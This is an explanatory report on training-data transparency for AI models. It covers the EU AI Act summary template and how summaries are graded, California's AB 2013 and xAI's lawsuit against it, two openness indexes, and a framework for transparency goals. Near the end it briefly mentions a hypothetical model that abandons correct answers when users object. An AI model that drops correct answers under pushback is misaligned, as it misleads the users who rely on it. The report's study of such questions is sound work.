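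| Users and competing companies | Learning how others have used their data and models, and avoiding dependence on one supplier | Names of the models that generated training data |

The template is much more useful to some of these groups than to others. People can learn from it whether a company trained a model on its users' chats, but researchers get much less of what they need. The Georgia Tech team that studied Olmo's social reasoning needed millions of individual documents, which no summary of this kind could have replaced.

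### The three sections of the template

In the first section, the developer identifies itself and the model, states when it last collected data, and describes the languages covered. It also selects one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that it includes both a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion.

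The second section covers the sources of the data, and the amount of detail varies by source.

| Source | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any such licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names, if they are already public; otherwise a general description |
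| Websites that the developer scraped | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, or a description of any that are not on the market |
| Anything else, such as scanned books or human ratings | A description in words |

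A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If the nearly 200,000 titles in Books3, for example, average 100,000 words, the collection comes to about 27 billion tokens. A developer would not have to name Books3 if it used the collection as a separate dataset alongside more than about 900 billion tokens of other public text.

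For scraped websites, the developer must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company and a small one each scrape 2 million domains, the large one must list 200,000 and the small one only 1,000. A local newspaper that ranks 250,000th will not appear on either list. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but developers may refuse.

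The rule is also unclear for models trained on more than one type of data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) points out that the Commission wants the list to be "representative" across text, images and video but doesn't specify how to compare them. If text sites fill the top 10% of a single ranking, the list could leave out a site that supplied much of the video. The ranking also depends on the unit, since photographs take up far more disk space than articles, and a company can choose whichever measure reveals less. Open Future had proposed a separate list for each type of data.

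The gap is larger for web text that someone else collected. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, counts as a public dataset and not as scraping by the developer, so a company that takes all its web pages from Common Crawl names the archive and lists no domains. Outsiders can still check whether a website is in the archive if the company also names the edition it used.

In the third section, developers have to explain how they respect copyright opt-outs. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Developers also describe how they remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, from the training data.

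### What developers may leave out

Developers don't have to publish the exact data mixture, identify individual works, or name the publishers who licensed data to them. The Commission's reason for not requiring the names is that those publishers already know about the contracts they signed. That makes sense for the publishers but not for a journalist whose employer licensed her articles without telling her, or for a researcher who wants to know which newspapers shaped a model's account of the news.

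The Commission bases these limits on a passage in the Act's preamble, under which a summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". Open Future thinks the Commission gave up too much. The template accepts general descriptions of filtering, so a company could write only that it used state-of-the-art filters. A researcher studying gender bias would not learn whether the company had balanced the data.

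The questions on synthetic data would also leave out much of what mattered in the subliminal-learning experiments, because a developer has to name the model that generated the data but doesn't have to disclose the instructions that model was following.

### Why open-source models are not exempt

Under Article 53(2) of the Act, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

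Developers of open-source models must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. The Act's preamble explains that releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The extraction experiments support this, since the weights of Llama 3.1 gave almost no sign that Meta had used *Sandman Slim*.

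The same reasoning counts against part of the exemption. The technical documentation for regulators includes where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how much computing power training took. The weights do not reveal this information either, yet an exempt developer does not have to document it for anyone. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* criticises the underlying assumption that open-source models are highly transparent by nature. It notes that Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral's models all came with barely any information about their training data.

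A developer who publishes every document in the training set must still fill in the form. Doing so takes little work compared with preparing the data for release, and a songwriter can read the form much more easily than a dataset of a few trillion tokens.

### How researchers grade the summaries

The AI Office has not published a standard for judging whether a summary is good enough. Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, wrote one of their own. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, break the template down into 242 questions and give each summary two grades:

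- **Transparency:** whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- **Usefulness:** whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

A grader gives each answer a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* assigns every question a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how important the information is, and skips questions that don't apply to the model. In simplified form, each score is

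score = Σ (weight × mark) ÷ Σ weight

If a section had two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer who answered only the second would score 1 ÷ 26, or about 4%. A score of 95% or more is an A+, and anything below 25% is an F.

Separate grades for transparency and usefulness are helpful because a company can fill in the form properly without producing a very useful summary. Aleph Alpha's summary for its Kolibri-1 model has an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for usefulness.

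The grades also have limits. The weighting of the scores is a matter of judgement, and the second researcher checked the first one's marks instead of grading separately. Optional fields count towards the total, so a company can do everything the law requires and still lose points. Most importantly, the graders assume that an answer is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a clear and complete summary could get an A even if it is false.

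In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to grade, and one of those did not claim to be a summary under the Act. By August the number had risen to 39. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary but could not find one for.

The 46 include gpt-oss. In a summary, OpenAI would have to state whether it scraped websites itself, name the largest public datasets it used and list the most heavily scraped domains. This would not settle everything that outsiders have tried to infer from the model's weights and tokenizer, but a newspaper publisher could learn more from the list of domains than from all the work on odd tokens.

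### Open models at both ends of the ranking

Developers of downloadable models wrote both the best and the worst summaries. The table gives percentages from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra for comparison. The last three columns are transparency scores for individual sections. Baguettotron and Monad are small models from Pleias, a French company.

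| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets | Scraped data | Synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Apertus | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 47 | 46 | 73 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 | 41 | 54 | 0 | 56 |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4 and nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's summary is the better of the two.

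Microsoft's document for Phi-4 omits whole fields. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the document as a summary under the Act. Phi-4 dates from 2024, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

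The top scores are partly due to simple data. Pleias and the Apertus team apparently did no scraping of their own for these models, so they could answer "no" and leave the hardest section blank. The questions on scraped data did apply to Apertus 1.5, and its transparency score fell to 86, from 90 for the earlier version. Bria AI trained its image generator only on licensed pictures, about which the Commission asks almost nothing. Its summary scored 95 for usefulness, although a photographer could not learn from it whose pictures Bria had licensed.

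### What is usually wrong with them

The large companies cluster in the middle of the ranking for transparency and near the bottom for usefulness. None of the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above a C for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the usual faults, as they stood on 7 August:

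- **They are hard to find.** OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its documentation of the models.
- **They name no scraped websites.** The lab had not found a single company that listed the domains it had crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not block them.
- **They omit the edition of Common Crawl.** Without it, nobody can check which pages the developer used.
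- **They hedge.** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which does not reveal whether it did.
- **They do not make clear which models they cover.** Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them differently.

The missing domain lists are the most serious fault, because the rules specifically require them and they are the part most useful to rights holders. Reddit, for example, has sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary contained nothing about the domains it had scraped.

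The companies have said little in reply. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond. The Apertus team met the researchers, accepted their criticisms and promised to use them in its next summary. In a later overview, the lab gave both the original Apertus summary and the one for version 1.5 a transparency score of 68 for general information.

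*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small open-source teams can write good summaries, rich companies can too. This is right about the effort involved, but a team that has already published its data has no secrets left to protect and usually has less to fear from a lawsuit. Its success therefore does not show that disclosure would carry as little risk for OpenAI.

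Enforcement has just begun. The lab reports, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly but does not check whether particular works were in the training data, so an author who doubts a summary would have to go to court or look for evidence in the model.

### California's twelve items

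California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the purpose of the system.
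3. The number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why.
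10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting.
11. When it first used each dataset.
12. Whether it used synthetic data.

The California law exempts a few kinds of system, such as those that only serve security purposes, fly aircraft or belong to the military. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) finds no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. Anyone who substantially changes a model by fine-tuning it and then offers it to the public also counts as a developer.

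The text of California's law requires some disclosures that the EU rules do not. Its first item covers the sources or owners of all datasets, however small, and its fifth explicitly covers copyright. But the law does not define "high-level summary" and sets no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

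OpenAI's disclosure shows how little a company can write under these terms. It covers all of OpenAI's systems together and sorts their data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. Anthropic goes through the items one by one and explains more, but neither company names a single dataset, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin.

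Readers who already knew that OpenAI trains on web pages and chats learn almost nothing from its California summary. The EU's summaries have similar faults, but they cover particular models, and the AI Office can enforce the specific requirement to list domains. To enforce its own law, California would first have to persuade a court that a list of broad categories is not a high-level summary.

### What the court decided about xAI

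Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argued that the law violates the US Constitution in three ways. It said that making a company publish its trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits. It also said that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing the company to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow. The day after suing, xAI posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets.

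The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement of the law against it while the case continues. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through his order claim by claim.

Bernal agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but a company has to identify its secrets specifically. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general, in what Bernal called "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods unusual.

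The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that make companies publish information, but they are more lenient with commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries probably were commercial speech, since they help people choose between products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and requires no more than necessary. He did not believe xAI's argument that no consumer could use the information, but he had too little evidence to judge whether the law required more than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than a likelihood.

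He found it too early to accept the vagueness claim and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

*When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the order did not declare the law constitutional. The order also did not decide how detailed a summary has to be.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and its ruling will decide only whether to suspend the law for now. Meanwhile the law remains in force. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the court's choice of free-speech test to affect other AI transparency laws too.

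### Disclosure and trade secrets

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that it asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has still not named a secret it would have to reveal. Both arguments depend on what "high-level" means. If a disclosure like OpenAI's is enough, the law takes no secrets from anyone and tells the public very little. If the law requires the names of datasets, it becomes useful and xAI's complaint becomes more serious. Sokhansanj makes a related point, that xAI's case would be much weaker if California accepted the disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted.

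The Commission tried to settle this conflict in advance by deciding source by source what developers must reveal. Another Californian law, SB 53, on the safety of advanced models, lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A similar rule for training data would protect companies, but it would also let them initially decide what rights holders could see.

Some of this information is much more valuable to a rival than the rest. A data mixture or a good filter can take many expensive training runs to get right, but the EU does not require companies to describe either in detail. It is harder to see how a company would lose an advantage by disclosing that it used a particular edition of Common Crawl, which anyone can download. xAI itself acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. A list of 200,000 scraped domains falls in between, since it could help a competitor, but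 much of it would probably consist of sites that any large crawler visits.

Companies also have a legal reason for secrecy. Authors and publishers are suing several of them for copyright infringement, and a detailed summary could supply evidence. The Dublin lab found that none of the datasets at issue in these lawsuits appeared in the summaries it had read by August. This does not prove concealment, since the developers may not have used those datasets for the models in question. But protecting companies from liability would be a poor reason to weaken the EU's rule, because the first purpose the Commission lists is helping rights holders enforce their rights.

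### Whether a list of contents is enough

Will Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that even much more detailed summaries would disappoint, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why someone put it there or how anyone could challenge the choice. People build datasets by trial and error but later describe the process as if they had planned each step, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

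He gives web crawlers as an example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older English-language sites that many pages link to. A list of domains would not show how the crawler chose them.

The objection applies even more strongly to filtering. Suppose a developer scrapes a large forum and keeps only the posts that resemble encyclopedia articles, which removes most posts by teenagers. The developer's summary correctly lists the forum among the top domains, so a reader would reasonably assume that the model learned from the teenagers' posts. To object to the filter, the reader would need to know that it exists, what it removed and what the developer was trying to achieve.

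But many people who use these summaries don't need to know why the developer chose the data. A novelist who wants to sue or ask for payment needs to know whether the developer used her book, not whether an engineer chose it for its prose or downloaded it by accident. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz make the same argument about privacy watchdogs, who cannot judge whether a model might have learned from sensitive data without knowing what the data were.

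The contents of training data are also easier to check than a company's reasons for choosing them. A company can write a sensible explanation for any choice, and outsiders can rarely show that the real reason was different. Researchers found leaked ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's training data by searching the text. No explanation of Ai2's choices would have revealed the puzzles, because Ai2 had not meant to include them.

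Orr is right that the current laws require too little disclosure about developers' decisions, but they do require some. California requires developers to describe how each dataset serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it, and the EU requires them to describe the purposes and behaviour of crawlers. Companies could give far fuller answers than they do. For filtering, publishing the code, as Ai2 does for Olmo, would be better than any written answer, because a researcher can run it on the forum and count the posts it keeps. The code would still not explain why Ai2 chose that filter over another, so a researcher would have to ask the people who chose it.

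## Scoring openness: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the European Open Source AI Index

The grades for EU summaries cover one document about training data, while two other projects score openness more broadly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores companies on what they disclose about their main model, and the European Open Source AI Index grades individual models on what their developers release.

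### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). "Foundation model" is their term for the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and give one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use after release.

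Twenty indicators concern training data. One reads "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" Another covers "the composition of languages". The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the standard for each. A company earns the point for size with a figure as rough as 3 trillion tokens of text. For languages, it has to give a percentage for every language that makes up at least 1% of the text. The indicator for "data replicability" requires a list of all public training data and a list of all training data available from third parties, two of the three things the Open Source Initiative asks for.

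The Foundation Model Transparency Index team invited 23 companies to take part in the 2025 edition, and seven wrote their own reports. The team wrote reports on six others from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points during this stage.

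### Whether open weights predict disclosure

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the weakest areas. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of the five points for the properties of their data, such as its size and languages. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test questions, an overlap researchers found in Olmo's data. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still showed this edition as the latest in July 2026.

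The table gives the scores of the five developers of open-weight models, with Writer, a company that keeps its weights closed, for comparison.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | How it acquired its data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 (closed) | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
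| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 1 |

The open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed developers averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 account for all of this lead. Those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The median score was higher for the closed developers (37) than for the open-weight ones (32).

Open weights are a poor proxy for disclosure, since one developer of a downloadable model scored 26 and another scored 95. But five companies are too few to establish how releasing weights affects disclosure in general.

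Who a company sells to may matter more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that IBM, AI21 and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks when they build it into a product. This can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon is in the same group and scored 39.

### What the European index grades

Radboud University in the Netherlands hosts the European Open Source AI Index. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), treat openness as a matter of degree with several parts, much like press freedom. The index covers models that their developers describe as open, and grades each one as open, partial or closed on 14 criteria:

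- Five on availability: the training data and the weights, each graded separately for the base model and the finished one, and the training code.
- Six on documentation: explanations of the code and of the hardware and architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet describing the training data.
- Three on access: a packaged version of the model, an API, and the licences.

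*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains why pretraining and fine-tuning data are graded separately. Developers often publish the fine-tuning data but withhold the much larger pretraining data, and a single grade would hide this difference. For example, Ai2 published the post-training data for Tülu 3, but the largest version starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is secret.

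Several companies may also have fine-tuned a model, one after another. Skywork-OR1 starts from a model that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen on answers from R1. Even if Skywork published every example it used, outsiders would still lack the data from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the model may have kept traits from those earlier rounds of training. Blankvoort therefore wants developers to disclose every dataset in the chain, and reports that many claim full openness but leave some out.

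### Four levels of data disclosure

In July 2026 Blankvoort distinguished four levels at which a developer can disclose training data, each with its own main use. The last column adds what someone would still be missing at each level.

| What the developer discloses | Main use | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A list of data sources | Assessing rights | How much text came from each source |
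| The exact data mixture | Evaluating the model in theory | Which documents the developer kept |
| The filtering method | Replicating the dataset | The text to run the filters on |
| The full dataset | Building open-source models | What the filters removed |

Few developers provide all four, so the index accepts any one of them as satisfactory. This standard is lenient, because a company could meet it by describing its filters without naming a source. A novelist could not tell from that description whether her book was in the training data. Blankvoort acknowledges the problem and advises people to check whether a model's data is open enough for their own purpose.

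The policy is also hard to reconcile with the written rules in the European Open Source AI Index's *main-database*, which give the top grade only to models whose training data sources are all "open for inspection or shared". Blankvoort (2025) had also taken the stricter view, arguing that any model described as open must publish its training data.

### DeepSeek-R1 under both schemes

Both projects have assessed DeepSeek's R1, a well-known open-weight model. The table lists its FMTI points beside the notes from its entry in the European Open Source AI Index.

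| Subject | FMTI | European index |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 of 20 points | Undocumented apart from rough size and languages |
| Weights | 1 of 1 | Available for both the base and the finished model |
| Training code | 0 of 1 | None |
| Computing power | 4 of 9 | Part of one criterion on hardware and architecture |
| Usage, impact, monitoring and safeguards after release | 0 of 24 | Not graded |

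DeepSeek earned its five points for data by disclosing the size of the data, which models generated synthetic examples and why, and in general terms how it filtered the data and for what purpose. It disclosed that it pretrained on web pages and e-books, but it earned no point for how it acquired them because it did not make clear whether it had collected them itself or used existing datasets. DeepSeek also reported that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned indirectly from those models, although DeepSeek did not choose them as teachers.

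*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) scored an earlier version of the European table by giving 1 point for an open grade, half a point for partial and none for closed. If R1 is graded by applying the index's rules to the index's notes on it, this scoring gives roughly 6 points out of 14, or a little over 40%. R1's FMTI score is lower, at 32%, mostly because the two indexes cover different subjects. Without the FMTI's 36 indicators on use after release, R1 has 25 of 64 points, or 39%.

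The two indexes therefore roughly agree on R1, though for different reasons. The weights account for about a third of R1's points in the European index but only one of its 25 points in the FMTI.

The two indexes differ far more on IBM and AI21. In the European Open Source AI Index list of August 2026, which seems to run from most to least open, DeepSeek's R1 is five places above IBM's Granite, and AI21's Jamba is below Meta's Llama 4. In the FMTI, IBM scored about three times as high as DeepSeek, and AI21 more than twice as high as Meta. The European list covers newer versions of Granite and Jamba, which may explain some of the difference. The FMTI also gives points for information that companies supply only in their reports to it, and a company can earn all 20 points for data without publishing its dataset. For example, a company can meet the indicator on outside access to the data by naming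 one independent organisation that has access.

The entries can also go out of date. In December 2025 the European index still listed no peer-reviewed paper on R1, although the FMTI team had already used one from *Nature* in its scoring.

### Equal points for unequal facts

In the FMTI, a change log is worth one point, which every company earned, and a breakdown of the subjects in the training data is worth the same. In the European index, a missing datasheet seems to count as much as missing pretraining data.

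In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, Kalra (2025) replies on behalf of the European index that no single set of weights would suit everyone. A researcher needs code and data to reproduce a result, while a musician cares more about attribution and where the training material came from. The index therefore shows each criterion separately. The FMTI also publishes scores by subject, which can reverse the overall order. For example, AI21 ranks above DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba overall but below them on the properties of training data.

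This is a good answer for readers who look at the separate grades. But both projects also rank companies or models, and weighting the grades equally is as much a choice as any other weighting.

### Points for unverified statements

FMTI scorers check whether a statement meets the standard for a point, not whether it is true. DeepSeek earned two points for reporting that it filters out personal information, hate speech and spam, which nobody outside the company can verify without the data. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) make the same complaint about DeepSeek's technical reports. The European index is less exposed to this problem because its scores often depend on files that anyone can open. But Blankvoort warns that even a dataset with an open licence may contain copyrighted works.

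The FMTI team now gives a company the point for a reproducible evaluation only if the company publishes the code and prompts. For capability evaluations, only AI21 and IBM did so.

A company can also earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't know the answer, for example that it has no information about how its data workers are treated, or that only its cloud provider knows how much energy the training used. The team introduced this rule partly because of conversations with companies, and it helps outsiders find out whom to ask. But a company that has the information and explains why it is withholding it usually gets no point. Google, for example, argued that details of its training data could help someone poison the data.

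### Comparing one year with another

The score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures come from different tests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The team made some indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for statements as vague as "a language model can generate text".

The 2025 edition also covered a different set of companies. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged less than 22 points. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, but IBM and Writer gained so much that the average for the nine fell by only 5 or 6 points. Mistral fell the most, by 37 points, but it had also stopped writing its own report and switched its main model from open to closed weights.

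The researchers acknowledge these complications and point to specific information that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. These examples show that some companies now disclose less, but the drop in the average greatly overstates how much less the same companies disclose.

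### Documents and understanding

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection to the index's first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, they argued that it measured how well a company documents a commercial product rather than transparency, which Lambert defines as "openness in good faith".

The 2025 edition partly accepts this description. It presents the index as a measure of companies and excludes nonprofit and academic developers because their practices differ. Olmo and Apertus therefore have no score, even though outsiders can search their training data. The index also favours companies that put effort into reporting. Almost every answer from IBM followed the format of the examples the index team had supplied, and companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not.

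None of the 100 FMTI indicators covers whether anyone can explain why a model behaves as it does, and neither do the 14 European criteria. Some of the information they cover would still help an investigator. One FMTI indicator covers which other models a model derives from, including any teacher used for distillation, and seven companies disclosed this. An auditor could use it to decide where to look for an inherited preference for owls, but the company would earn the same point whether or not the teacher had that preference.

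The researchers' best defence of the index is that it leads companies to publish new information. In 2024, companies did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

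## How to state a transparency goal and choose the documents it needs

The two indexes score disclosure in general, but people usually have a specific question. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs different documents from an engineer who wants to rebuild the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, by Michaelov and colleagues, examines how much access scientists need for each kind of research conclusion.

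### Which access supports which conclusion

They describe three problems with closed models, meaning systems that take in text and return only text. The versioning problem is that a finding may stop being true when the provider changes the model. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the research on them.

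The credit assignment problem is that a user can't tell which part of a system produced a result. A chatbot that multiplies large numbers correctly may be sending them to a calculator, and a refusal may come from a separate filter. Most providers also add hidden instructions to the user's message, and even small differences in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably.

The information restriction problem is that generated text leaves out most of what a model computes. One test sentence describes Marissa, who has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", since only leaves would work as a pillow. The model may generate neither word, in which case its answer doesn't show which of the two has the higher probability. Asking it to choose between the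 two is a different test, which favours models with more training in answering questions.

The paper's conclusions are as follows.

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that someone else can verify, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only if the provider fixes the versioning problem | Yes |
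| Compare models | Only if the provider also fixes the credit assignment problem | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the provider fixes all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The last answer is "sometimes" because the weights contain the result of training but no record of how training produced it. Suppose a researcher finds a part of a network that responds to French legal language and suspects that the model learned it from the records of the Canadian parliament. The researcher can locate that part and see what happens when it is switched off using only the weights. To test the suspicion, the researcher needs the training data, to look for other sources of such language, and checkpoints, to see when the response appeared. With the training code as well, the researcher could train a small model without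 the parliamentary records. Several training runs with different random seeds would strengthen the conclusion.

The table's "yes" for evaluation does not hold for some claims. Anyone with the weights can establish that a model scores 80% on a certain maths test. To establish that it can solve such problems in general, they also need to know whether the test questions were in its training data. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion and in a checklist for researchers, but not in the table. The access a researcher needs therefore depends on exactly what they claim.

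The right to download a model is also not much use to someone who can't run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project run widely used open-weight models on their own hardware and let researchers examine the models' internals for free.

### The parts of a transparency goal

The same approach works outside science if the goal also covers who is asking and how they could check the answer. A complete transparency goal, in a form that extends the paper's table and is not an established standard, answers six questions:

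1. Who should be able to establish something about the model?
2. What exactly should they be able to establish?
3. Which artifacts do they need?
4. What method would they use?
5. How often would the method give a wrong answer, and what would it cost?
6. How could they check that the artifacts are genuine and complete?

Policymakers often leave a gap between the second answer and the third. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "specification gap". California, for example, requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information. A patient who reads "yes" still doesn't know whether the developer has her medical records. To find out, she would need some kind of access to the data.

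That access can be partial. Shen and colleagues describe two options between a written description and the full dataset. With membership access, a person submits a document and learns whether it is in the dataset. With subset access, the developer releases part of the data, a limited set of samples, or the prompts it used to generate synthetic text. Blankvoort's four levels of disclosure don't include these options, which are useful for goals that concern one document or one kind of data.

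The sixth question covers two faults. A developer may disclose data it did not use, or leave out data it did use. Outsiders can test for the first fault, within the limits of membership inference, by checking whether the model predicts the disclosed text unusually well. The second is much harder to detect because outsiders don't know what text to test.

### Five goals for one release

Suppose a company releases a model called Larkspur, with 7 billion parameters. It publishes the weights, the tokenizer, the inference code and a two-page model card. According to the card, the company trained Larkspur on 3 trillion tokens of "web pages, books and code" and post-trained it on "high-quality synthetic conversations". The press release calls the model transparent. Five people could restate "transparent" as specific goals that the company either meets or does not.

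| Who | What they want to establish | What the company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist | Whether the training data included a copy of her novel | A search service covering every stage of training, with the source of each document |
| A developer | That its own team can train a model scoring within 2 points of Larkspur on ten named tests | The full data, the filtering and training code, all settings and the training logs |
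| A tester | How much Larkspur's score on a maths test owes to leaked questions | The prompts and scoring code for the test, and searchable training data |
| A researcher | Which examples taught Larkspur to drop correct answers when users object | The individual post-training examples, the models and instructions that produced them, the training code, and checkpoints from before and after each stage |
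| A safety auditor | How often Larkspur gives usable help with a defined set of dangerous requests, before and after hostile fine-tuning | The company's own test prompts, scoring rules and raw answers, the base model, and a record of what it filtered from the data |

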